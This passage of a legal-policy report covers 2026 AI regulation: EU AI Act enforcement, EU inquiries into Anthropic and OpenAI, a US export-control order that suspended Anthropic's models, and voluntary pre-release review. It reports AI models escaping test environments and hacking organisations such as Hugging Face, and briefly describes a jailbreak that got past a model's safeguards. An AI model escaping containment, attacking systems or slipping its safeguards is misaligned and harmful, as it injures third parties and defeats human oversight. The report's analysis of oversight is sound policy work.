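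Legislators limited the first two changes. National authorities still supervise AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. They also supervise businesses that only use a developer's app, unless those businesses belong to the developer's group. The AI Office would supervise the clinic's app if the model's developer made it and it was not a medical device, but would have no role if an independent company made it.

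The office received strong powers for this work. It can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms during an inspection and order companies to keep data. If national law requires a judge to authorise an inspection, the judge may check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not review whether it is necessary. The office can fine companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover. Before finding a breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings. The Court of Justice can cancel or change any fine.

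One safeguard against widening by purpose is that the office may use information it collects under these powers only for the AI Act. According to the preamble, officials may transfer information between AI Act and Digital Services Act cases only if the company agrees. For example, a regulator that obtained a platform's records to check an AI system could not freely use them to police the platform's content.

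The Omnibus mostly reduced or delayed the burden on companies further down the chain. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether a product's AI counts as high-risk. It postponed the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which could include the clinic's app.

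But it also banned two more uses of AI from December 2, 2026: making sexual images of real people without their consent, and making child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell a system intended for either use, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such material. The ban could therefore apply to an ordinary image generator as well as a specialised "nudification" app. The preamble lists filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and says any tracking of misuse should comply fully with EU privacy and data protection law.

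The Omnibus widened oversight considerably, then, but by a vote of the legislature, and much of the change concerned who enforces existing duties.

### The Commission's powers over models

The Act's chapter on models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. The Commission's powers now range from asking questions to taking a model off the market, and most are subject to conditions.

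The Commission's mildest power is to request information, and the European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the current wording. The Commission may ask for a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information sought, the deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. These conditions make it hard for the Commission to demand everything a developer knows about its users.

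If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model after consulting a board of the member states. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Under Article 92, the Commission may demand access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

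Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The article does not repeat that condition for a recall, even though a recall is harsher. The only express limit on a recall is that it must be "necessary and appropriate", so a provider facing one would probably have to rely on the EU's general principle of proportionality.

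Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the breach was intentional or negligent. The maximum for a developer with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million. A modifier with €20 million in turnover that has crossed the one-third threshold could be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of its annual revenue. The Commission must weigh proportionality when setting a fine, but small companies still have good reason to care where the threshold is.

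### What the Act leaves out

The patient who asks the clinic's app about a rash has no duties under the Act, because the definition of a deployer, which Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. This exclusion applies even to the new ban on sexual images, which forbids businesses to use AI for that purpose but leaves private users to criminal law.

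The Act also excludes AI systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page. Selling a general-purpose model to an army therefore does not exempt it if the developer also sells it to a hospital.

The exclusions for research are harder to apply, partly because there are several. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. However, *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes a passage from the preamble that makes clear that the duties apply once the company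 puts the model on the market.

The Act can also cover a model that a company does not sell. The guidelines count a model as placed on the market when the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used only to run experiments would probably fall outside the Act, but one that writes the code for a public chatbot might be covered. Kwon and Casper read the exemption for scientific research as narrow, because research must be the sole purpose, but they note that nobody has tested its boundaries.

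The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of the main training run, and developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce risks throughout that lifecycle. If a company later releases such a model, the internal testing before release therefore falls within both the period of continuous risk assessment and the period that the research exclusion appears to protect.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

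Incidents in 2026 made this a practical dispute. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, convened the panel of scientists that advises the AI Office. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the office followed the panel's advice and asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Some lawyers replied that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with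 Hugging Face.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on December 4, cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, so neither company yet faces a formal case. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is a somewhat different legal argument from the official's.

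The official's argument depends on the effects of a model's escape. But the Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model breaks out and hacks someone has not supplied it to anybody. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help the argument either, since the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. If the Commission relied on market effects alone, it would be extending the Act by interpretation to models that legislators had apparently left out, which would be scope creep in the full sense even if the reason were good.

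The argument about risk assessment has more support in the text, at least for a model that the developer has since released or was already selling in some form. The developer's duties would then cover the model's whole life, including the tests. Both companies have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and Kwon and Casper read the rules on serious incidents as applying across a model's lifecycle. The guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model among the incidents a developer must report, and give the escape of a model's parameters as an example. They are less clear about whether a model breaking into somebody else's computers counts.

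There is a serious case for bringing these tests under oversight somehow. Companies often run models internally with fewer safeguards and more access than any customer gets, and the people at Hugging Face were no safer for the fact that the model that attacked them was unreleased. If the exclusion covers everything that happens before release, the Commission can do little about an escape until the developer decides to sell the model. Under the present wording, the Commission would find it hardest to regulate a model that a company uses only for research and never releases.

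## Export controls on access: the 2026 order to Anthropic

The AI Act lets the European Commission take a model off the market. No federal statute in the United States gives officials a comparable power, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with a letter based on export law. Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew its controls after 18 days and no court ruled on them, so the law is still unsettled on whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into a model that stays on an American server.

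### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before launch and approved its release.

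On Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic with a concern about Fable 5. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the government asked for a pause and didn't get one. But a source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

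The letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He mentioned a risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

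In export law, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Some of Anthropic's staff were foreign persons. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that night, including Americans, whom the order didn't restrict. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

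After two weeks of talks, a second letter on June 26 exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, so government-approved organisations regained access to it while the version built for the public stayed offline. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) interprets this as part of a wider change, from controlling objects such as chips and model weights to deciding who may use a capability and for what.

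Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The terms appear in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols and standards for current and future releases, though the order had covered only two models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and provided for no hearing or appeal.

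### What the jailbreak unlocked

The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much the jailbreak unlocked.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities.

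Anthropic replied the same night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all the models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

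Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, but its account is specific enough for others to check, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its position in an open letter. The government has published no evidence for its account. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the government's letter to Anthropic rested on its own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is hard to see how the center's analysis could support an emergency shutdown.

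Officials still had reason to worry. A narrow bypass proves that the filters can fail, and someone else might find a broader one. Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will. Officials who believed on June 12 that anyone with a subscription might soon have Mythos-level hacking abilities would not have wanted to wait for a second report. The eventual fix was a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

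### The two legal grounds

The June 12 order was an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once and which the government doesn't publish. Commerce had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, they often precede a public rule. The letter to Anthropic instead restricted access for all foreigners, and it cited two sources of authority.

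One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on exports of civilian technology with military uses. Section 4817 sets up two steps. First, several departments together identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American developers and whether the controls would work, and they must give the public notice and a chance to comment. Second, under section 4817(b)(1), the Commerce Secretary imposes controls on the technologies identified in the first step. This provision expressly allows interim controls, including "informing a person that a license is required for export".

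Congress therefore approved of letters, but only for technology that has passed through the first step. Two House members from each party asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public process before it treated the two models as an emerging technology. Kessler testified a month later that the letter went through no interagency review and needed none, because the other departments sign off on licence applications, not letters. That doesn't resolve the matter, because the process in section 4817 should come before any letter. If the government had already identified models like these, the problem would largely disappear.

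Section 4817 also has limits that are hard to reconcile with a worldwide ban. In setting the level of control, the Secretary must take into account which countries already face restrictions, and who will use the technology and for what purpose. The Secretary also may not use this power on anything described in section 1702(b), a provision of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the export regulations as lacking this protection. That may be true of the regulations in general, but section 4817 incorporates it by cross-reference, so anyone challenging the use of that section could invoke the protection.

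The other authority was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under the statute. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries under US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. The provision does not mention Canada or the United Kingdom.

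Its definitions are narrow too. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance unit of the armed services or a national guard, and civilian spy agencies come under a separate section. A military-intelligence end use means building, running or repairing particular kinds of military equipment in support of such a unit. Hacking a power company's network for the Chinese army might qualify if the attack tools count as military equipment, but someone would have to argue that. The Harvard essay notes that the letter didn't explain which end uses the models made possible. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic's right to apply was of little use.

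### Three theories of what Anthropic exports

Both grounds apply only to an export or something the law treats as one. An export ordinarily means sending a controlled item abroad. A "deemed export" happens inside the United States, when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If an American firm shows a controlled chip design to a French engineer in Texas, the law treats the firm as having exported the design to France.

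Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might have meant to control. The choice between them decides who needs a licence.

| Person | If the export is the weights | If the export is a dangerous output | If the export is access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer on a temporary visa who handles the weights | Licence needed | Only for such outputs | Licence needed |
| Foreign researcher who gets working attack code from Fable 5 | No | Licence arguably needed | Licence needed |
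| Canadian lawyer who uses Fable 5 to summarise a contract | No | No | Licence needed |

Export controls fit the model's weights most easily. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so handing them over looks much like handing over a blueprint. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom were probably needed to repair the safeguards.

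Even this theory has a gap. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in an analysis on Mondaq that export law defines "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. The letter named no such item. The regulatory definition does include the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI chatbots existed. A Biden-era rule put the weights of advanced models on the control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

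Rozenshtein's argument from outputs uses the same definition. If a model writes instructions that someone needs to develop or use controlled hacking software, those instructions may themselves be technology. The user receives them, so a release has clearly taken place. This is the most promising theory for the government because it concerns what officials feared.

Treating a model's outputs as exports would not easily justify Lutnick's letter, however. The Harvard essay objects that the letter controlled the two named models and identified no outputs, and that BIS does not count potential access to technology as a release. An output that nobody has requested yet is only potential access. Most outputs are also harmless, so banning all of them would require proof that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate out the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. The same attack code would also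 be an export when it came from GPT-5.5 or Haiku 4.5, so, based on Anthropic's test results, Commerce would have had to send many more letters.

Only the third theory, that access is itself an export, justifies cutting off every foreign user, but the letter may not have adopted it. Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model.) Mayer Brown, by contrast, read the letter as treating remote access as a release. If Phillips-Robins was right, Anthropic shut down more than the law required. But Anthropic faced criminal penalties and had received the order that afternoon, so it could hardly have risked relying on the narrower reading. The vague drafting therefore gave the government more control than clear drafting might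 have.

### The case against treating access as an export

For 17 years, the Commerce Department had told companies that remote computing is a service, not an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered an inquiry about grid and cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines. According to a lawyer's summary (DeButts, 2014), the bureau concluded that supplying computing capacity is not itself subject to the regulations, as long as the provider doesn't export controlled software or technology. If the customer uses the service to send something abroad, the customer is the exporter.

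A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with deemed exports. Burns (2013), in slides for a meeting of research universities, summarizes it as meaning that a cloud company's foreign IT staff are "no problem". The third opinion, Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), is closest to Anthropic's business. It dealt with online stores where customers use all of an application's features in the cloud without downloading it. According to Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014), BIS reaffirmed its position because the provider of such a service does not ship or transmit software or technology to the user. Morgan Lewis added that some common practices of cloud companies could still bring them under the rules.

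Although these opinions answered particular questions and an agency may change its mind, BIS had not withdrawn them. Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website after the letter to Anthropic.

When BIS revised the definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that a foreign person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received the technology in it. It also explained that theoretical access is not enough and that the technology has to be revealed. Someone who asks Fable 5 about a contract sees an answer but learns nothing about the model's weights, architecture or code.

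Commerce would most likely reply that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities from its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this, so it would struggle to dismiss the danger. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, access may gradually reveal it.

The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly can't read. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from object code to source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a chatbot's answers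 one.

This comparison is good but incomplete. The exclusion of object code applies to releases inside the United States, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. Copying an ability by distillation may also be more practical than recovering source code by reverse engineering. But distillation takes many queries, so the risk of it would justify limiting query volume or banning known offenders much better than it would justify requiring a licence for each foreigner who asks a single question.

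The government could also argue that the older opinions addressed a different kind of service. In 2009 BIS was thinking of customers who brought their own programs and rented a machine to run them, whereas a frontier model can give customers knowledge they didn't have, including how to break into a computer. Reddie observes that the technology stays in the United States while the capability becomes available worldwide. If that never counted as an export, a regime meant to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile armies would have a large gap. This is a strong argument for changing the law, but as an account of current law it depends on Rozenshtein's theory about particular outputs.

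A list of named countries doesn't by itself justify a worldwide ban. The best defence is that Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationality. Section 744.22(b) covers diversion as well as direct use, and an account in Toronto might belong to a Russian officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding of a risk had a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, but considers a licence requirement for all foreigners, regardless of country or use, unprecedented. The same defence would also justify restricting accounts in the United States, since a Russian officer could pose as a customer in Ohio, and it would extend to most other online services, which don't know their users' nationality either. Applied consistently, it would require proof of identity to use any service that BIS considers risky.

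Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the regulations exempt software already widely available to the public. According to the Harvard essay, Fable 5 might qualify. But this defence would be hard to combine with the argument that using a chatbot doesn't reveal the model inside it. If that argument is right, offering the chatbot to the public doesn't obviously publish the model either.

Nobody in Washington had a clear statutory power to stop the release of a dangerous model, as critics of the letter mostly acknowledge. Just Security concluded that without broader safety rules, one-off private directives may be the only option Commerce has. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter came. Mayer Brown suggests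 a more orderly course that needs no new statute. BIS could publish a control in a holding category of its list, with technical parameters that apply to every developer. Companies would then at least know what is controlled, though this wouldn't establish that access counts as an export.

### Businesses with the model inside their products

The letter was addressed only to Anthropic, but within hours it affected companies further down the supply chain. Many businesses had connected Fable 5 to their own tools through Anthropic's API. Some of those connections switched to the newest model automatically, so a firm could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to.

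In a second analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that compliance might extend well beyond people who log in to Claude. A sales platform, a coding tool or an autonomous agent could pass a foreign employee's request to the model without the employee knowing which model was being used. The firm advised companies to find every integration that could call the two models, check which foreign nationals could reach them directly or indirectly, and keep records of when they cut off access.

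Suppose the clinic's app had run on Fable 5. Under the theory that access is an export, a licence would have to cover a nurse on a temporary visa or a French tourist asking about a rash before either could open the app. The clinic would have to ask its patients about their immigration status, even though it had never trained a model or received a letter from the government.

It is less clear whether the clinic would be breaking the law. Section 744.22(b) places the licence requirement on whoever BIS informs, which in this case was Anthropic. But the export statute also forbids anyone to cause, aid or abet a violation, so a business that knowingly left the model available to foreign staff would have risked breaking the law. The government hadn't published the order, so businesses had to work out their duties from Anthropic's statement and news reports until Bloomberg published the letter on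 June 16.

The order was scope creep in the full sense. Congress wrote the export control statute with technology transfers in mind, and an agency used it, without a new law or public rule, in a way that cut off the customers of a company's customers. The order named only two models, far fewer than any threshold in a frontier statute would cover. Spencer Fane notes that the June 30 letter offers those customers no protection if they are cut off again, and that most contracts were poorly suited to the 18-day gap because it was longer than the outages service credits are meant for and shorter than the failures that justify termination.

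### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One such customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sells lawyers drafting and case-management software built on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, asking the court to set the order aside and saying it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

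Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority, because neither the statute nor the regulations treat cloud access as a release of technology. It also argued that the models and their answers are protected informational materials. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small company that falls behind in a fast-moving market can't catch up. The government could have replied that Legion had lost its best tool but still had others, since Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

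The court never had to rule, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). This outcome favors the government, since a short order that ends in negotiation is difficult to test in court. The developer needs to get its product back online and repair its relationship with the government, and the order may be gone before a customer's case is ready. Commerce lifted the controls but kept its reading of the law. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary route in the president's executive order of June 2.

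### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act when the letter went out. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act to extend BIS's authority over exports and transfers to remote access to controlled items, including the power to issue licences and impose penalties. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22.

The sponsors of the Remote Access Security Act were more concerned with access to chips than to chatbots. A Chinese company that can't lawfully buy the best American AI chips can rent time on them in a data center in a third country, and under BIS's long-standing position the rental is not an export. People who think that oversight falls short see this as an obvious loophole. Closing it would burden mainly cloud companies. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill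 could significantly disrupt compliance systems based on the nearly twenty-year-old understanding that remote access is not an export, and that companies will probably need more customer verification and more paperwork for individual transactions.

The bill counts against the government's position on Anthropic, because the House would have had little reason to give BIS authority to license remote access if BIS already had it. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS lacks that authority. But legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove a doubt, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. The vote carries more weight alongside the three advisory opinions, because the House was responding to the law as Commerce had described it.

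Passing the bill would remove the main objection to treating access as something BIS can control. It would not by itself establish that a model is a controlled item, provide the public process that section 4817 requires, or extend a rule about named countries to Canada. The bill was still pending in Congress when Mayer Brown wrote about the June letters, and it needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature to become law. A bipartisan group of senators has introduced a companion bill, S. 3519.

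## Voluntary review and government-approved customers

The voluntary route that Kessler mentioned to the House committee comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order invites developers to show their most capable models to the government before release and states that it creates no licensing requirement. By the end of the month, OpenAI was offering its newest model to only about 20 customers, and officials were commenting on the list of customers.

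### The executive order of June 2

The government was already testing some models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before and after launch. The White House then drafted an order with a 90-day review period. According to PPC Land, Trump put off signing it after objections from industry, including David Sacks, and the final version cut the period to 30 days.

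Section 3 of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review works:

1. Officials develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", which include hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
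2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early.

The order puts the 30-day review before the release to trusted partners, though news reports usually describe it as coming before public release. If the partners then had exclusive access to the model for two weeks, the public could wait 44 days from the start of the review.

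The order says early access should strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model before criminals do can use it to find and fix flaws in its own systems. Another section directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. So from the start, the order gave officials a role in choosing customers, but being chosen was meant to be a benefit.

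The licensing clause limits only section 3. It provides that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so officials can't cite section 3 as the basis for a licence. But the clause doesn't forbid them to use other powers, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that agencies already have by law. Commerce's letter to Anthropic relied on export law, so it didn't contradict the clause, though it may have gone against the spirit of the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer who believed that officials were running a licensing scheme would have to base a lawsuit on some other law.

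Unlike the thresholds in state law, the NSA's is secret and depends on tested ability instead of computing power. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. The NSA director could lower it without outsiders ever finding out, whereas New York needs a new statute to change its threshold of 10^26 operations. There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret, since published ones might help attackers and would tempt developers to train for them. Those are weaker reasons for hiding which models the government considers covered.

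The order addresses ordinary users mainly as possible criminals. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecutions, under existing statutes, of people who use AI to break into computers.

### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

The government first applied the idea of trusted partners to OpenAI, weeks before the framework was complete. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

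OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies. The limits applied to all three versions of the model, including Luna, which cost a fifth as much as the flagship, Sol. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the company, Sol had not reached OpenAI's own critical threshold for hacking ability. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

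Accounts differ on how much say the government had over the list. In its public statement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It told reporters that the company supplies names and the government gives feedback. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access customer by customer. The memo is probably the more accurate account, because Altman had less reason to be diplomatic in it. None of these accounts mentions a customer whom officials turned down.

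The government gained a say over OpenAI's customers by combining two requests. A list of trusted partners does little harm to anyone else if the public release follows on schedule, since the partners only get access earlier. But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back the public release, which left the partners on the list as the only customers. That week, the company that fine-tunes models for medical conversations could not have bought access to GPT-5.6 unless it was on the list, even though nobody had found anything wrong with the company or its product.

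OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". In the statement Cybersecurity Dive quotes, it complained that the process kept the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. This is awkward for the government because the order's stated reason for having trusted partners was to help defenders.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman said in an interview that the company had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and made many changes (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

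OpenAI said it had received a green light. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies (*Scoop*, July 8, 2026). Both statements can be literally true, because no statute required OpenAI to get permission, but the company still waited until it thought it had permission.

### The unpublished August framework

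The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework, and the White House said they met the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, the administration went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but decided not to publish it. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Outsiders know about the contents mostly from unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings.

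According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The June order had asked officials to measure cyber capabilities. National security is much broader and could include biological weapons or foreign propaganda, so the framework may have widened the purpose of the review without a new order, let alone a statute. It's also possible that the NSA still applies only its cyber tests and that the phrase changes nothing, but nobody outside the process can check.

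The framework is also narrower than the order because it leaves out open models, whereas the order made no distinction between open and closed ones. It states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. But the case for review before release is strongest for these models, since their weights can't be recalled. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

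The exclusion matters most for Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot, whose open models come close to the American frontier. A voluntary American review probably wouldn't have reached them anyway. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

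Some smaller American laboratories see the exclusion as a threat. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If a hospital's purchasing department starts asking whether the government has reviewed a model, a laboratory outside the framework has no good answer. The review would then influence what businesses buy without imposing any duty on them.

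During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If that is right, the framework affects how companies use unreleased models internally, the area where Kwon and Casper found that regulators have little independent information. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This makes the tests more realistic, but any delay comes after the developer has planned a launch.

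The framework was still unpublished in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even whether one took place. Altman said, though, that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Businesses that build on these models can't tell whether the next model will reach them on time, or how to become a trusted partner.

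### The Joint Commitment of September 29

On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page document in which the companies promise to control and audit their own models. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. The Cato Institute calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while the White House calls it an accord on "super intelligence", the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI.

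The document describes four layers of control but gives no dates, so on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. The table combines the promises with the deadlines in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
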